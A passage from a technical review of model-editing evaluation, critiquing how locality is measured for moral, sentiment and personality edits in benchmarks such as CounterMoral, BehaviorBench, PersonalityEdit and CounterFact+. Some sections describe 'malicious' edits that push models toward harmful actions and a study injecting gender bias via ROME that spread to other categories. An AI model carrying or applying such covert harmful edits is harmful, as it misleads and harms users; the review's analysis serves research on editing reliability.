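Ripa and Davies began with the usual metric, the share of neighbourhood answers that stay the same, and every method got the same score. They took this to mean that the outputs had not changed at all. That would be surprising, because ROME lowers GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score on CounterFact by almost three points. A fault in the metric is at least possible, since they had already dropped MEND from the study because of a likely bug in the software library they were using. Either way, a metric that gives the same score to LoRA and to SERAC, which doesn't change the model's weights, can't be used to compare them.

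They replaced it with the average change in the probability of a judgment:

$$
\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x',\,y)} \big|\,P_{\text{edited}}(y \mid x') - P_{\text{original}}(y \mid x')\,\big|
$$

Here $x'$ is a neighbourhood prompt and $y$ is presumably the original judgment, which should still apply. ROME's score of 0.0004 means the probability changed by 0.04 percentage points on average.

LoRA's score of 0.0009 is a small change, but the probability of any particular word after an open-ended sentence is often small too. Suppose GPT-2 XL assigns "dishonesty" a probability of 0.001 after "Embezzling funds from a company illustrates". If an edit reduced that probability to zero, the recorded change would be only 0.001. LoRA's score could therefore mean that its edits left neighbouring judgments almost unchanged or that they erased them.

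Another check in the same paper suggests that this floor affected the results. Ripa and Davies subtracted the unedited model's probability for the new judgment from its probability for the original one. The difference was clearly positive for utilitarianism, slightly positive for deontology, and close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. GPT-2 XL chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so a difference that stays close to zero across hundreds of cases probably means the model gave neither judgment much probability. The next table lists this difference and the neighbourhood change for each theory.

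| Theory | Original minus new, before the edit | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Clearly positive | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.0013 | 0.0074 |
| Deontology | Slightly positive | 0.0006 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 | 0.0029 |
| Virtue ethics | About zero | 0.0001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0005 |
| Care ethics | About zero | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With all four methods, the change is largest for utilitarianism, second largest for deontology, and close to zero for the other two. The simplest explanation is that a probability already near zero can hardly fall further. For utilitarianism, ROME's standard deviation is 0.0123, more than nine times the mean, so a few cases must have moved far more than the rest.

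The same check makes the perfect reliability scores less convincing. Ripa and Davies chose unconventional judgments as a stress test, reasoning that a method that could move a model away from ordinary ethics should also be able to improve it. But if GPT-2 XL was hardly more likely to answer "generosity" than "interference" before the edit, there was no established answer to replace.

The neighbourhood prompts also leave out the questions most at risk. For an edit about stealing from a store, they cover other offences, such as insider trading, tax evasion and forgery, but not whether stealing from a store is illegal or harms the shopkeeper. Those missing questions could share the edited key, as a politician's other positions do, and in FOE ROME did the most damage to those positions. The metric would also miss a change of tone in a longer answer. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected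 Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports such a change after a factual ROME edit that barely changed the model's yes-or-no probabilities.

Ripa and Davies call the neighbourhood scores promising at first glance, but acknowledge that "the evaluation method and prompts we chose for locality are limited".

### BehaviorBench and its three tiers

Huang and colleagues study agents, which are models that make decisions and act on them, and call their approach Behavior Editing. An edit can change what the model would do in a scenario or how it judges an action that someone else describes. In one scenario, a student is discussing who did what in a group project. The model can share credit with the others or exaggerate its own part, and an edit can push it toward either choice. Huang and colleagues call the first direction benevolent and the second malicious.

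The BehaviorBench benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets or parts of datasets, arranged in three tiers based on psychological theories of moral development.

| Tier | What it tests | Sources | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral sensitivity | Noticing that an everyday situation involves a norm | Social Chemistry 101 | Judgment |
| 2. Moral judgment | Deciding fairly clear cases | ETHICS, Jiminy Cricket | Judgment |
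| 2. Moral judgment | Choosing an action in fairly clear cases | MoralChoice, low ambiguity | Action |
| 3. Moral agency | Choosing an action in a dilemma | MoralChoice, high ambiguity | Action |

Huang and colleagues measure a model's overall morality by "moral accuracy", the share of its answers that match the dataset's labels. Unedited models score lower in the third tier than in the first, which they take as a sign that the third tier's dilemmas are harder. Some of that tier's labels are also more disputable. In one dilemma, the family of a terminally ill patient who can't speak asks a doctor to end the patient's life, and the dataset labels refusal as the good action. Many thoughtful people would disagree, so a lower score here may reflect disagreement with the labels rather than worse ethical judgment.

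The main experiments use ROME, FT-M and in-context editing on nine open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen with seven or eight billion weights. The in-context method puts the desired behaviour in the prompt without worked examples. An appendix reports roughly similar success with MEMIT, LoRA and GRACE, which keeps its edits in a lookup table attached to the model. Huang and colleagues also tested 20 proprietary models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using only the in-context method because they had no access to the weights.

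ROME and FT-M usually produced the target answer in the edited scenario, for both benevolent and harmful edits. In-context editing was less consistent. On the proprietary models, it worked much better for benevolent edits than for harmful ones, and newer models resisted harmful edits more. Resistance to instructions in a prompt is not evidence that the same models would resist a change to their weights.

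### One edit and the other scenarios

To look for wider effects, Huang and colleagues compared a model's moral accuracy on many scenarios before and after a single edit. They report "extensive shifts" across models and tiers. ROME and FT-M shifted accuracy more than in-context editing did, and whether the edit changed an action or a judgment made no substantial difference. In-context edits also shifted the accuracy of the proprietary models, though the newest ones shifted least.

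Huang and colleagues show the size of these shifts only in bar charts without printed values, and the text gives no figures for any method. The charts also show little about direction. In the conference version, the main chart covers five open-weight models but plots only harmful edits. Benevolent edits appear beside harmful ones only in a breakdown by type of ethics for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In that breakdown, ROME and FT-M had more effect than in-context editing in both directions, and benevolent in-context edits brought only limited gains. Questions about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing, and questions about deontology were the least.

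It is unclear whether this breakdown measures spread, because Huang and colleagues describe it in terms of efficacy, which they define as success on the edited scenario. The breakdown bears on locality only if it shows that a benevolent edit to one scenario improves answers about others, in which case it is important evidence.

A team with some of the same members had found a similar pattern with prejudice. According to a summary on the project page for *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, the earlier paper *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) used ROME to insert one gender-biased sentence into Llama-3-8B. Measured bias rose for gender and also for race, religion, sexual orientation and most other categories. Again, ROME and fine-tuning had much stronger effects than in-context editing.

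By the paper's own definition, these wider changes are failures. Huang and colleagues state the goal of Behavior Editing as a constrained optimisation:

$$
\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f^*(x),\, y^*)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad f^*(x) = f(x)\ \text{ for all } x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{E}}
$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $f^*$ is the edited model, $y^*$ is the target answer, and $\mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the set of questions that express the edited scenarios. The constraint forbids any change to answers about other scenarios. If an edit about sharing credit for a group project also changes what the model would do as a doctor, it violates the constraint, even if the new answer is kinder. Yet Huang and colleagues, who call their method precise, also list changes to other scenarios among their main findings, as a second capability of the method.

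They could avoid the contradiction by counting all moral questions as the edit scope, much as Hwang and colleagues intend a personality edit to affect conversation generally. The wider shift would then count as propagation. But an editor has to choose the scope before the test, because every outcome would count as a success if the scope could be one scenario when the edit stays local and all of ethics when it spreads.

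### A changed outlook or a favoured answer

A fall in moral accuracy could mean that the model has become more tolerant of wrongdoing, or that the edit made one answer, such as "acceptable" or "A", more likely whatever the question. Huang and colleagues balanced the labels in their samples, which helps to distinguish some of these possibilities, but not all. The table shows a hypothetical test in which half the actions are acceptable, half are wrong, and the unedited model judges 90% of each correctly.

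| After the edit, the model | Acceptable actions judged correctly | Wrong actions judged correctly | Moral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges as before | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Answers "acceptable" to everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Understands each case but excuses all wrongdoing | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reverses its old judgments | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If accuracy falls to about 50%, the model may be giving the same answer every time, judging actions permissively, or guessing. A fall far below 50% is more informative, because the model must still distinguish right from wrong to get most answers wrong. Huang and colleagues don't compare their results with 50% in the text or report accuracy separately for acceptable and wrong actions.

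Their main control is a set of tests unrelated to morality, which they ran on Llama-3-8B after five edits of each kind. These are the only results on wider effects for which the paper gives numbers. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, NaturalQuestions has open-ended ones, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and NLI has questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

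| Method and direction | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.20 | 33.00 | 99.60 | 85.20 |
| ROME, harmful | 61.76 | 33.52 | 99.56 | 84.56 |
| ROME, benevolent | 61.00 | 33.12 | 99.44 | 84.48 |
| FT-M, harmful | 61.16 | 33.20 | 99.60 | 85.12 |
| FT-M, benevolent | 61.36 | 32.68 | 99.60 | 85.08 |
| In-context, harmful | 62.00 | 33.56 | 99.40 | 85.20 |
| In-context, benevolent | 62.00 | 33.44 | 99.40 | 85.20 |

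No score moved by more than 1.2 points, so the edits did not break the model in general. They could still have damaged its answers to moral questions alone, since the damaging edits in FOE also left general scores almost unchanged.

Two of the four tests are weaker controls than they look. About 62% of the answers in the full BoolQ dataset are "yes", so a model that always answered "True" would score about the same as Llama-3-8B did before and after the edits. The mathematics score is suspiciously high, at 99.6%, even though the instructions asked for a bare number with no working. Llama-3-8B's successor, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 84% of the school mathematics problems in Cao and colleagues' test. The GSM8K column therefore probably doesn't measure how well the model solves problems.

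NLI is the most useful of the four here because it also requires "True" or "False", and a model that always gave the same answer would have lost much of its 85%. The edits evidently did not create a general preference for either word. They might still have created a preference for "acceptable" over "wrong", or for option A over option B, which NLI would not detect.

Three checks would make the test much more informative. The first is to ask both "Is this wrong?" and "Is this acceptable?" about each action. A model whose outlook has changed will give opposite answers, while a model that favours "yes" will answer yes to both. The second is to edit a plain fact using the same answer format and see whether moral accuracy falls as far. The third is to compare edits in different directions on the same scenarios. If benevolent edits raised accuracy on other scenarios well above its starting level,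 simple damage would be an unlikely cause. Huang and colleagues don't report the first two checks, and their comparison of directions has the ambiguity described above.

### Why the two studies disagree

The kind of model can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested ROME on a version of Llama-2-7B. Ripa and Davies used Llama-2-7b and measured a neighbourhood change of 0.0014, about five times the figure for GPT-2 XL on the same broad actions but still tiny. Huang and colleagues used the chat version, which is among the models for which they report a wide shift.

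The choice of answers probably matters more. Each CounterMoral edit inserts its own unusual word. "Redundancy" may suit a list of special dates, but it doesn't fit a question about insider trading, so even if the edit leaks, the later layers are likely to favour another word. Many BehaviorBench questions share a few possible answers. If an edit makes the model favour one of them in one scenario, the same answer is available in hundreds of others, just as "opposes" is a possible answer about any of a politician's positions. The same amount of leakage could therefore barely affect CounterMoral scores but cause a large fall in accuracy on BehaviorBench.

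The two scoring methods widen the difference. CounterMoral averages small changes in the probability of a word that the model may never have been likely to produce. BehaviorBench counts chosen answers, so a slight change can turn a right answer into a wrong one when two options are nearly tied.

The wording of the questions may add to the leakage itself. CounterMoral sentences start with the action, while the open questions in BehaviorBench put a phrase such as "How would you behave when" before the scenario. If the scenario served as ROME's subject, this shared opening would have left some trace in every subject key and made the keys more alike. This could not explain the leakage from FT-M, which has no subject key and whose edits also spread widely in FOE.

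The wide shift in BehaviorBench is the better evidence about locality of the two results, because its test could have shown a shift or no shift. It makes leakage between moral questions likely, at least for ROME and FT-M, but it doesn't show that the model's values changed. An experiment could test the answer-format explanation directly by editing the same action twice, once to "creativity" and once to "acceptable", and then asking about other actions in both the "wrong" and "acceptable" wordings. If only the edit to "acceptable" lowered accuracy, the shared answers would be the likely cause.

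## Editing a model's own opinions and personality

There is no record of what a chatbot thinks of bananas, so whoever edits that opinion also decides which other answers should change. Some researchers allow the edit to change answers on only one named topic, while others edit the model's whole personality and want the change to show in most of what it says.

### Sentiment about one topic

ConvSent, the 2022 test by Mitchell and colleagues, covers 15,989 topics. They took 15,000 from a factual question-answering dataset and generated the rest, such as "ghost hunting", with GPT-3. For each topic, a BlenderBot chatbot with three billion weights wrote ten positive and ten negative replies, and a classifier checked their sentiment. Mitchell and colleagues edited a much smaller BlenderBot, with 90 million weights.

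The score ignores what the edited model writes and looks at how much probability it gives to the prewritten replies:

$$
\text{edit success} = \sigma(l_e^{+} - l_e^{-}) \cdot \min\!\big(1,\; e^{\,l_e^{+} - l_0^{+}}\big)
$$

Here $l^{+}$ and $l^{-}$ are the average per-token log-probabilities of replies with the right and the wrong sentiment, the subscript $e$ marks the edited model, and $0$ marks the original. The second factor lowers the score if the edit makes the right replies less likely.

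The first factor equals $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is how many times more probable a typical token is in a right reply than in a wrong one. An unedited model scores 50% on average if the edits target each sentiment equally often. A ratio of 1.5 makes a right reply of 20 tokens about 3,300 times more probable than a wrong one, but it raises the first factor only to 60%. A score of 99% requires a ratio of about 100, so a model could express the right sentiment in its own words and still score only a little above 50%.

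Mitchell and colleagues measure leakage using drawdown, the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on other topics. The table also includes a later test by Zhang and colleagues on a larger model. The two sets of drawdown figures may not be on the same scale.

| Model | Method | Edit success (%) | Drawdown (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-90M | MEND | 49.4 | 2.149 |
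| BlenderBot-90M | Retrieve the edit and put it in the prompt | 50.6 | 0 |
| BlenderBot-90M | SERAC | 99.1 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MEND | 50.8 | 3.42 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | SERAC | 62.8 | 0.26 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | FT-M | 46.1 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | ROME | 45.8 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MEMIT | 44.8 | 0.00 |

On BlenderBot, only SERAC clearly beat an unedited model. MEND altered the model's output on other topics without producing the requested sentiment. SERAC's lead was smaller on Llama-2, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the methods changes sentiment well.

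The zeros for ROME and MEMIT probably come from edits that did little, like the failed steering edits in FOE, rather than from perfect locality. When Zhang and colleagues used ROME to insert recent facts into the same model, 97% of the edits succeeded, but only 55% of the answers that should have stayed the same did.

ConvSent would also miss the most likely kind of leakage, which is to closely related topics. It checks for leakage using all the topics other than the edited one, so an edit about singing in the shower is paired with a question about the end of *Game of Thrones*. Mitchell and colleagues added closely related questions to two other tests in the same paper but not to this one. They didn't check whether an edit that makes a model favour vaccines also changed its answers about compulsory vaccination or doctors.

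The vaccine edit shows how inconsistently such a small model expresses an opinion. All ten printed replies after the edit lean positive, yet one calls vaccines a good thing and continues, "i don't agree with them, but i understand why they exist". In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues warned that oppressive governments might require companies to edit their chatbots to produce propaganda.

### Three traits on 2,000 topics

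PersonalityEdit, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, uses extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism instead of positive and negative sentiment. They chose 2,000 popular topics and had GPT-4 write opinions on each in the style of each trait. They also specified narrower facets, such as anxiety or depression for neuroticism, so that the traits would not be reduced to good and bad moods. For the French town of Arras, the extraverted opinion is a recommendation to visit for its history and culture, while the depressed one is that the town is "just another location to me".

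The topic named in an edit is the "inner" topic. The other 1,999 are "outer" topics, where nothing should change. The edit success and drawdown metrics come from ConvSent and use GPT-4's opinions as the prewritten replies.

Mao and colleagues also evaluated the edited models' text by accuracy and rating change. Accuracy is the share of replies that a trained classifier assigns to the target trait. Rating change is how much the edit changes GPT-4's score, from 1 to 5, for how well a reply fits the trait. The published changes go as high as 77, so they are presumably in hundredths of a point.

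| Model | Method | Edit success | Drawdown | Accuracy (%) | Rating change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEND | 55.49 | 1.11 | 35.50 | 7.81 |
| GPT-J | SERAC | 64.09 | 0.41 | – | – |
| GPT-J | Prompt | 38.43 | 12.23 | 34.50 | −6.81 |
| GPT-J | IKE | 47.42 | 2.74 | 39.25 | 27.50 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MEND | 48.61 | 0.79 | 29.82 | 28.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | SERAC | 51.74 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Prompt | 35.33 | 23.83 | 68.50 | 70.69 |
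| Llama-2-7B-chat | IKE | 45.75 | 14.11 | 72.00 | 77.49 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | SERAC | 52.28 | 0.37 | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Prompt | 37.88 | 15.03 | 67.00 | 74.35 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | IKE | 46.15 | 7.31 | 71.00 | 70.58 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Prompt | 45.45 | 22.04 | 60.49 | 64.40 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | IKE | 45.47 | 10.34 | 71.50 | 65.01 |

The table does not include ROME or MEMIT, and MEND is the only method in it that changes the model's weights, so the table provides little evidence about how locate-then-edit methods handle personality. The closest evidence is the ConvSent test on Llama-2, in which ROME and MEMIT hardly seemed to work.

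SERAC has no accuracy scores because its small second model did not produce fluent text. MEND's text was often incoherent too, and Mao and colleagues removed those cases before scoring the rest.

### Good likelihoods and poor text

On Llama-2-7B, MEND has higher edit success than IKE and the plain prompt, and its drawdown of 0.79 is far lower than IKE's 14.11. But its accuracy is by far the lowest of the three, with only 29.8% of its coherent replies showing the target trait. If the test targets the three traits equally often, a model unaffected by the edit would score about 33%. By this measure, MEND did not change the model's personality, though GPT-4 rated its replies slightly closer to the target than before.

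Part of the explanation is that the likelihood scores measure the probability the model assigns to each next token in a well-formed sentence written by GPT-4, so the model never has to write anything itself. When it does write, it continues from its own previous tokens, and one bad choice leads to others. Mao and colleagues add that MEND and SERAC are trained to optimize these same probabilities, which gives both methods an advantage on edit success and drawdown.

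The scores are also lower when a model expresses a trait in words unlike GPT-4's. Suppose a prompt makes Llama-2 sound neurotic but makes the tokens of GPT-4's sentences 30% less likely. The second factor in the formula is then 0.7, and if the first is 0.5, edit success is 35%. This is almost exactly the prompt's actual score, even though a classifier recognised the trait in 68.5% of the prompted model's replies.

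Drawdown is hard to interpret for prompts as well. Text at the start of a conversation affects every later answer, including those about other topics, which is presumably why the prompt scores badly. But an operator can leave the prompt out when the topic changes, which isn't possible with a change to the weights.

Even a trustworthy drawdown score would measure only part of locality. The outer topics test whether an edit about Coldplay changes the model's opinion of Arras, but not whether it changes what the model knows about Coldplay. If an editor used ROME with the band's name as the subject, a question about the band's members would share the edited key. In FOE, performance fell most on questions of this kind, and neither ConvSent nor PersonalityEdit includes any.

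### Editing the word "I"

Hwang and colleagues, who presented their method PALETTE at the EACL conference in March 2026, want a personality edit to affect a model's responses on every topic. They treat statements about oneself as if they were facts and edit them with r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, using only twelve edits per trait. In both automatic and human evaluations, the edited models, which included Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B, matched the target personality substantially better.

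An edit toward extraversion might change how the model completes "I like to spend my evenings" from "with a good book" to "with a big crowd of friends". The subject is "I", so r-ROME ties the new ending to the key at that word. Some of the same shift then also applies when the model writes "I think Coldplay is overrated" or "I would check the contract first". This spread was the method's main fault when the subject was a politician's name, but it is the purpose of a personality edit.

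ROME's penalty against essence drift probably does little when the subject is "I". The penalty uses a prompt like "Kamala Harris is a", which here becomes "I is a", a phrase that hardly occurs in English. Unless the editor rewrites that prompt, the rest of the model's self-description has almost no protection.

MEMIT did worse than r-ROME in this setting, and the arithmetic suggests why. All twelve edits have the same subject, so their keys nearly coincide. If $n$ edits share one key $k$ and MEMIT makes them together in one layer, its closed form reduces to

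$$
\hat W k = W k + \frac{nq}{1+nq}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i - W k), \qquad q = k^{T} C_0^{-1} k
$$

The layer returns roughly the average of the twelve value vectors. This average keeps what the vectors have in common but shrinks the part specific to any one statement to a twelfth of its size. Dong and colleagues found the same problem with several facts about a single person, John Smith.

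ROME makes edits one after another, and each search for a value vector starts from the layer's current output. The effects of earlier edits can therefore build up instead of being averaged, although only the last edit is guaranteed to hold exactly. That may be enough for personality, because an editor who wants a general lean toward extraversion doesn't need each edited sentence, such as one about evenings, to hold exactly.

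### What a personality edit should leave alone

Locality still matters when an edit is supposed to apply to every topic, because a trait affects only some aspects of what a model says. The table sorts a few questions for a model edited toward extraversion.

| Question or task | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Do you enjoy meeting new people? | Yes |
| What do you think of Coldplay? | The tone should, but the verdict need not |
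| Do you worry a lot? | No, this is neuroticism |
| Should the government raise taxes on the wealthy? | No |
| Which city is the Space Needle in? | No, though the model may sound livelier |
| Write a letter from a shy teenager | No, the "I" is someone else |

Hwang and colleagues checked the edited models for fluency and coherence, and tested their coding ability with HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They did not test whether editing one trait changed the others. HumanEval is also a weak test of an edit keyed to "I", because Python functions rarely contain the word, so a model could pass even if the edit had badly damaged how it describes itself.

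*Memory Inception* (2026), which steers a model through the stored vectors that its attention modules read, defines the kind of test that PALETTE lacks. The model answers a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), rating statements such as "Am the life of the party" from 1 to 5. If $s_j$ is the original score for trait $j$, $s'_j$ is the score after steering and $t$ is the target trait, the non-target drift is

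$$
D = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j \neq t} |s'_j - s_j|
$$

A questionnaire shows only how the model describes itself, so *Memory Inception* also has GPT-4o-mini score free replies, such as a note to someone nervous about an interview. The team could no longer find the exact definition of the off-target score it had used for those replies, so others can reproduce only the questionnaire's measure of drift.

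Some drift may not be a fault. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering a model toward agreeableness made it better at managing anger but slightly worse at tasks requiring self-assertion. Steering it toward openness improved creativity and adaptability but made it worse at managing responsibilities. The paper treats these trade-offs as evidence that the method works, because psychologists have found similar ones in people.

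If an editor only wants a more imaginative writing assistant, a change in the model's political views would be leakage, because the model can be imaginative without changing its views on tax. People high in openness tend to be more liberal, so the same reasoning could excuse the change, but only if the editor wanted to imitate a typical open person, politics included. Hwang and colleagues report no test of political opinions.

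### Where a trait shows up inside a model

ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers in the lower half of a model. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* finds that personality becomes readable in somewhat higher layers. The researchers told 11 open-weight models to answer with one of PersonalityEdit's three traits, recorded each layer's vector at the last prompt token, and trained a simple classifier to recover the trait from that vector.

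With three equally common traits, the vector can reduce the classifier's uncertainty by at most $\ln 3$, or about 1.099. In LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, the average reduction was 0.42 in the first four layers, 0.88 in the next four and 1.04 in the four after that. By layers 12–15 it was 1.098, so the classifier could identify the trait almost perfectly.

However, the prompt had named the personality the model should adopt, so a classifier that finds "neuroticism" in the middle layers may be detecting the instruction rather than a disposition of the model's own. Hase and colleagues also showed that, for facts, the layer where information is easiest to find is not necessarily the best one to edit.

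The editing method in the same paper avoids choosing a layer. As the model writes each token, the method checks the vector $R_\ell$ in every layer $\ell$. If that layer's classifier does not already report the target trait, the method adds

$$
\Delta_\ell = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(\hat p) - b - w^{T} R_\ell}{\|w\|}\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|}
$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and bias for the target trait. The shift is just large enough for the classifier to assign that trait probability $\hat p$. The model's own weights stay the same, so this is editing only in the broad sense.

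In the hard test, the prompt specifies one trait and the edit targets another. The method made an agreeable Llama-2-7B-chat neurotic in 45.2% of cases, but made a neurotic one agreeable in only 1.7%. The printed examples show that the second change is difficult because neurotic mannerisms persist. When asked about Murano, the edited model calls the Venetian island lovely and peaceful, but its answer still includes stammering and nervous smiles.

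MEND's mean success rate on Llama-2-7B-chat in this test was 31.8%, but all of its successes came from the two conversions toward extraversion, which the classifier accepted 97.0% and 93.9% of the time. The other four conversions scored zero. The mean is misleading because a model whose replies always looked extraverted to the classifier would score just as well.

Other evidence suggests that prompts usually outweigh interventions of this kind. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) adds fixed steering vectors for the Big Five traits and finds that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently override them. The difference may arise because a fixed vector stays the same size regardless of the prompt, whereas the classifier-based shift grows until the classifier detects the target trait. Even so, the classifier-based method succeeded in only 44.3% of cases on average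 on LLaMA 3.1 8B Base.

### The cost to other abilities

How much a trait edit harms a model's other abilities depends heavily on the test. The classifier-based edits lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, by at most 1.6 points for each of the three models. MEND lowered them by 2.8 to 6.6 points. But a model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single token, so an intervention that acts on every token has little opportunity to do damage.

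Changing a model's personality can make it worse at mathematics. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method called NPTI, which raises or lowers a Big Five trait by changing the activations of about 21,000 MLP neurons while the model runs. The unedited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct solved 75.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which call for written-out solutions. Its score fell by an average of 16 percentage points when a trait was raised and 41 when one was lowered. With openness lowered, the model solved about 9% of the problems.

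Their own method, DPN-LE, changes about 700 neurons. It compares each neuron's activations on 1,000 pairs of high-trait and low-trait samples and selects those with a large and consistent difference. A weighted version selects more neurons but changes some less. The table gives the average change in percentage points when the methods raise or lower a trait. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and HotpotQA has questions that need more than one fact.

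| Method | GSM8K: raise / lower | TriviaQA: raise / lower | HotpotQA: raise / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI | −16.0 / −40.8 | −5.1 / −6.5 | +0.5 / −1.5 |
| DPN-LE | −10.3 / −5.1 | −6.2 / −8.2 | −1.6 / −1.4 |
| DPN-LE, weighted | −7.1 / −5.9 | −4.0 / −5.9 | −1.0 / −1.0 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that changing fewer neurons preserves general ability better. The mathematics scores support this, but the factual scores don't. The plain version of DPN-LE changes about a thirtieth as many neurons as NPTI, yet it lost more on TriviaQA in both directions. Changing only a few neurons can evidently have a large effect on what a model recalls.

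The comparison also favours DPN-LE because its edits were weaker. On a ten-point scale of how strongly the model expresses the target trait, NPTI averaged 9.43 and DPN-LE 9.11. But Zheng and colleagues ran the ability tests with DPN-LE at a lower strength, a setting that scored 8.02 in a separate experiment. DPN-LE may have preserved some of the model's mathematical ability because it changed the personality less.

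They suggest that traits whose edits cause large losses share neurons with reasoning. In the weighted version, lowering extraversion reduced the GSM8K score by 17.9 points and raising neuroticism reduced it by 11.4, while lowering agreeableness did not reduce it. The persona itself could also be responsible, because the edits change how the model writes. After an edit that lowered agreeableness, for example, it began its advice on a workplace conflict with "Ugh, really?" A model that plays a withdrawn character may write shorter solutions and make more mistakes, and one that plays an anxious character may second-guess a correct answer.

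An experimenter could separate the two explanations by prompting the unedited model to adopt the same persona at the same strength and giving it the same problems. If its score fell as far as the edited model's, the loss would come from the persona rather than from damage to the model's reasoning.

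## What standard locality tests miss

An edited model can pass a locality test and still answer differently in ordinary use. The tester gives the model prompts from outside the edit scope, checks each response against a reference answer and reports the share that match as the locality score. That score depends on where the reference comes from, what text precedes the question, whether the model or the tester supplies the words of the answer, and how large a change must be to count. The usual choices tend to understate an edit's side effects.

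### Where the reference answer comes from

Yao and colleagues define locality as agreement with the original model, but two widely used scores compare the edited model with a dataset's answers instead. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a standard question-answering dataset, and used GPT-5-nano to compare its replies with the dataset's answers. The two agreed on only about 33% of the questions. On the rest, these scores compare the edited model with an answer the original model did not give, so they are a poor measure of what the edit changed.

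CounterFact's neighbourhood score has a similar weakness, because the model passes if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one, even if its most likely continuation is something else. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, scored an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two ways. The true answer was more likely than the inserted one on 89.3% of neighbourhood prompts, but it was the model's most likely continuation on only 21.3%. So on 68% of the prompts, the usual score counts the model as keeping an answer it would not have given. Some of these prompts allow other correct continuations, such as "of" after "François Bayrou, a native".

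A chatbot's own opinions have no dataset answer, so the only possible reference is the unedited model.

### Prompts that leave out the edited subject

Neighbourhood prompts in CounterFact never mention the edited subject. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, a prompt might test the model on Montesquieu's native language. ROME passes this test easily because the key at "Montesquieu" usually overlaps little with the key at "Darrieux".

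*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduces a harder test, CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each prompt. For example, the model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then completes a sentence about Montesquieu's, where the right answer is still French. The table gives the neighbourhood score as a percentage.

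| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, possibly because language models tend to repeat what they have just read, so each edited model should be compared with the unedited model on the same test. On GPT-J, ROME's gap to the unedited model grew from 4 points on CounterFact to 30 on CounterFact+, and MEMIT's grew from 1 to 23, while the gap for constrained fine-tuning grew only from 4 to 9. Constrained fine-tuning therefore looked best on CounterFact+ despite looking worst or joint worst on CounterFact, although its edits carry over less well to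 rewordings.

This kind of leakage can affect unrelated questions. After a ROME edit moved the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre led GPT-2-medium to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely. The neighbourhood score compares only two candidate answers, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' next-word predictions. On GPT-J, adding the edited statement to the prompt made this divergence about five times as large for ROME and eleven times as large for MEMIT. These ratios are more informative than the published values, which are tiny (around 0.00002 for ROME), probably because the code averaged over some 50,000 tokens instead of summing.

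FOE's same-issue questions mention only the unedited politician, but people often discuss politicians together. If a user asks how Harris and Kerry differ on taxes, the edit takes effect at "Harris" before the model reaches "Kerry". ROME's scores on FOE's questions may therefore overstate how well the edit preserves Kerry's position in such a conversation.

### Supplying the right words

Many tests use teacher forcing, in which software feeds the edited model the reference answer token by token and checks whether the model would have predicted each one. When the model gets a token wrong, the software supplies the right one and continues, so the model never writes its own answer.

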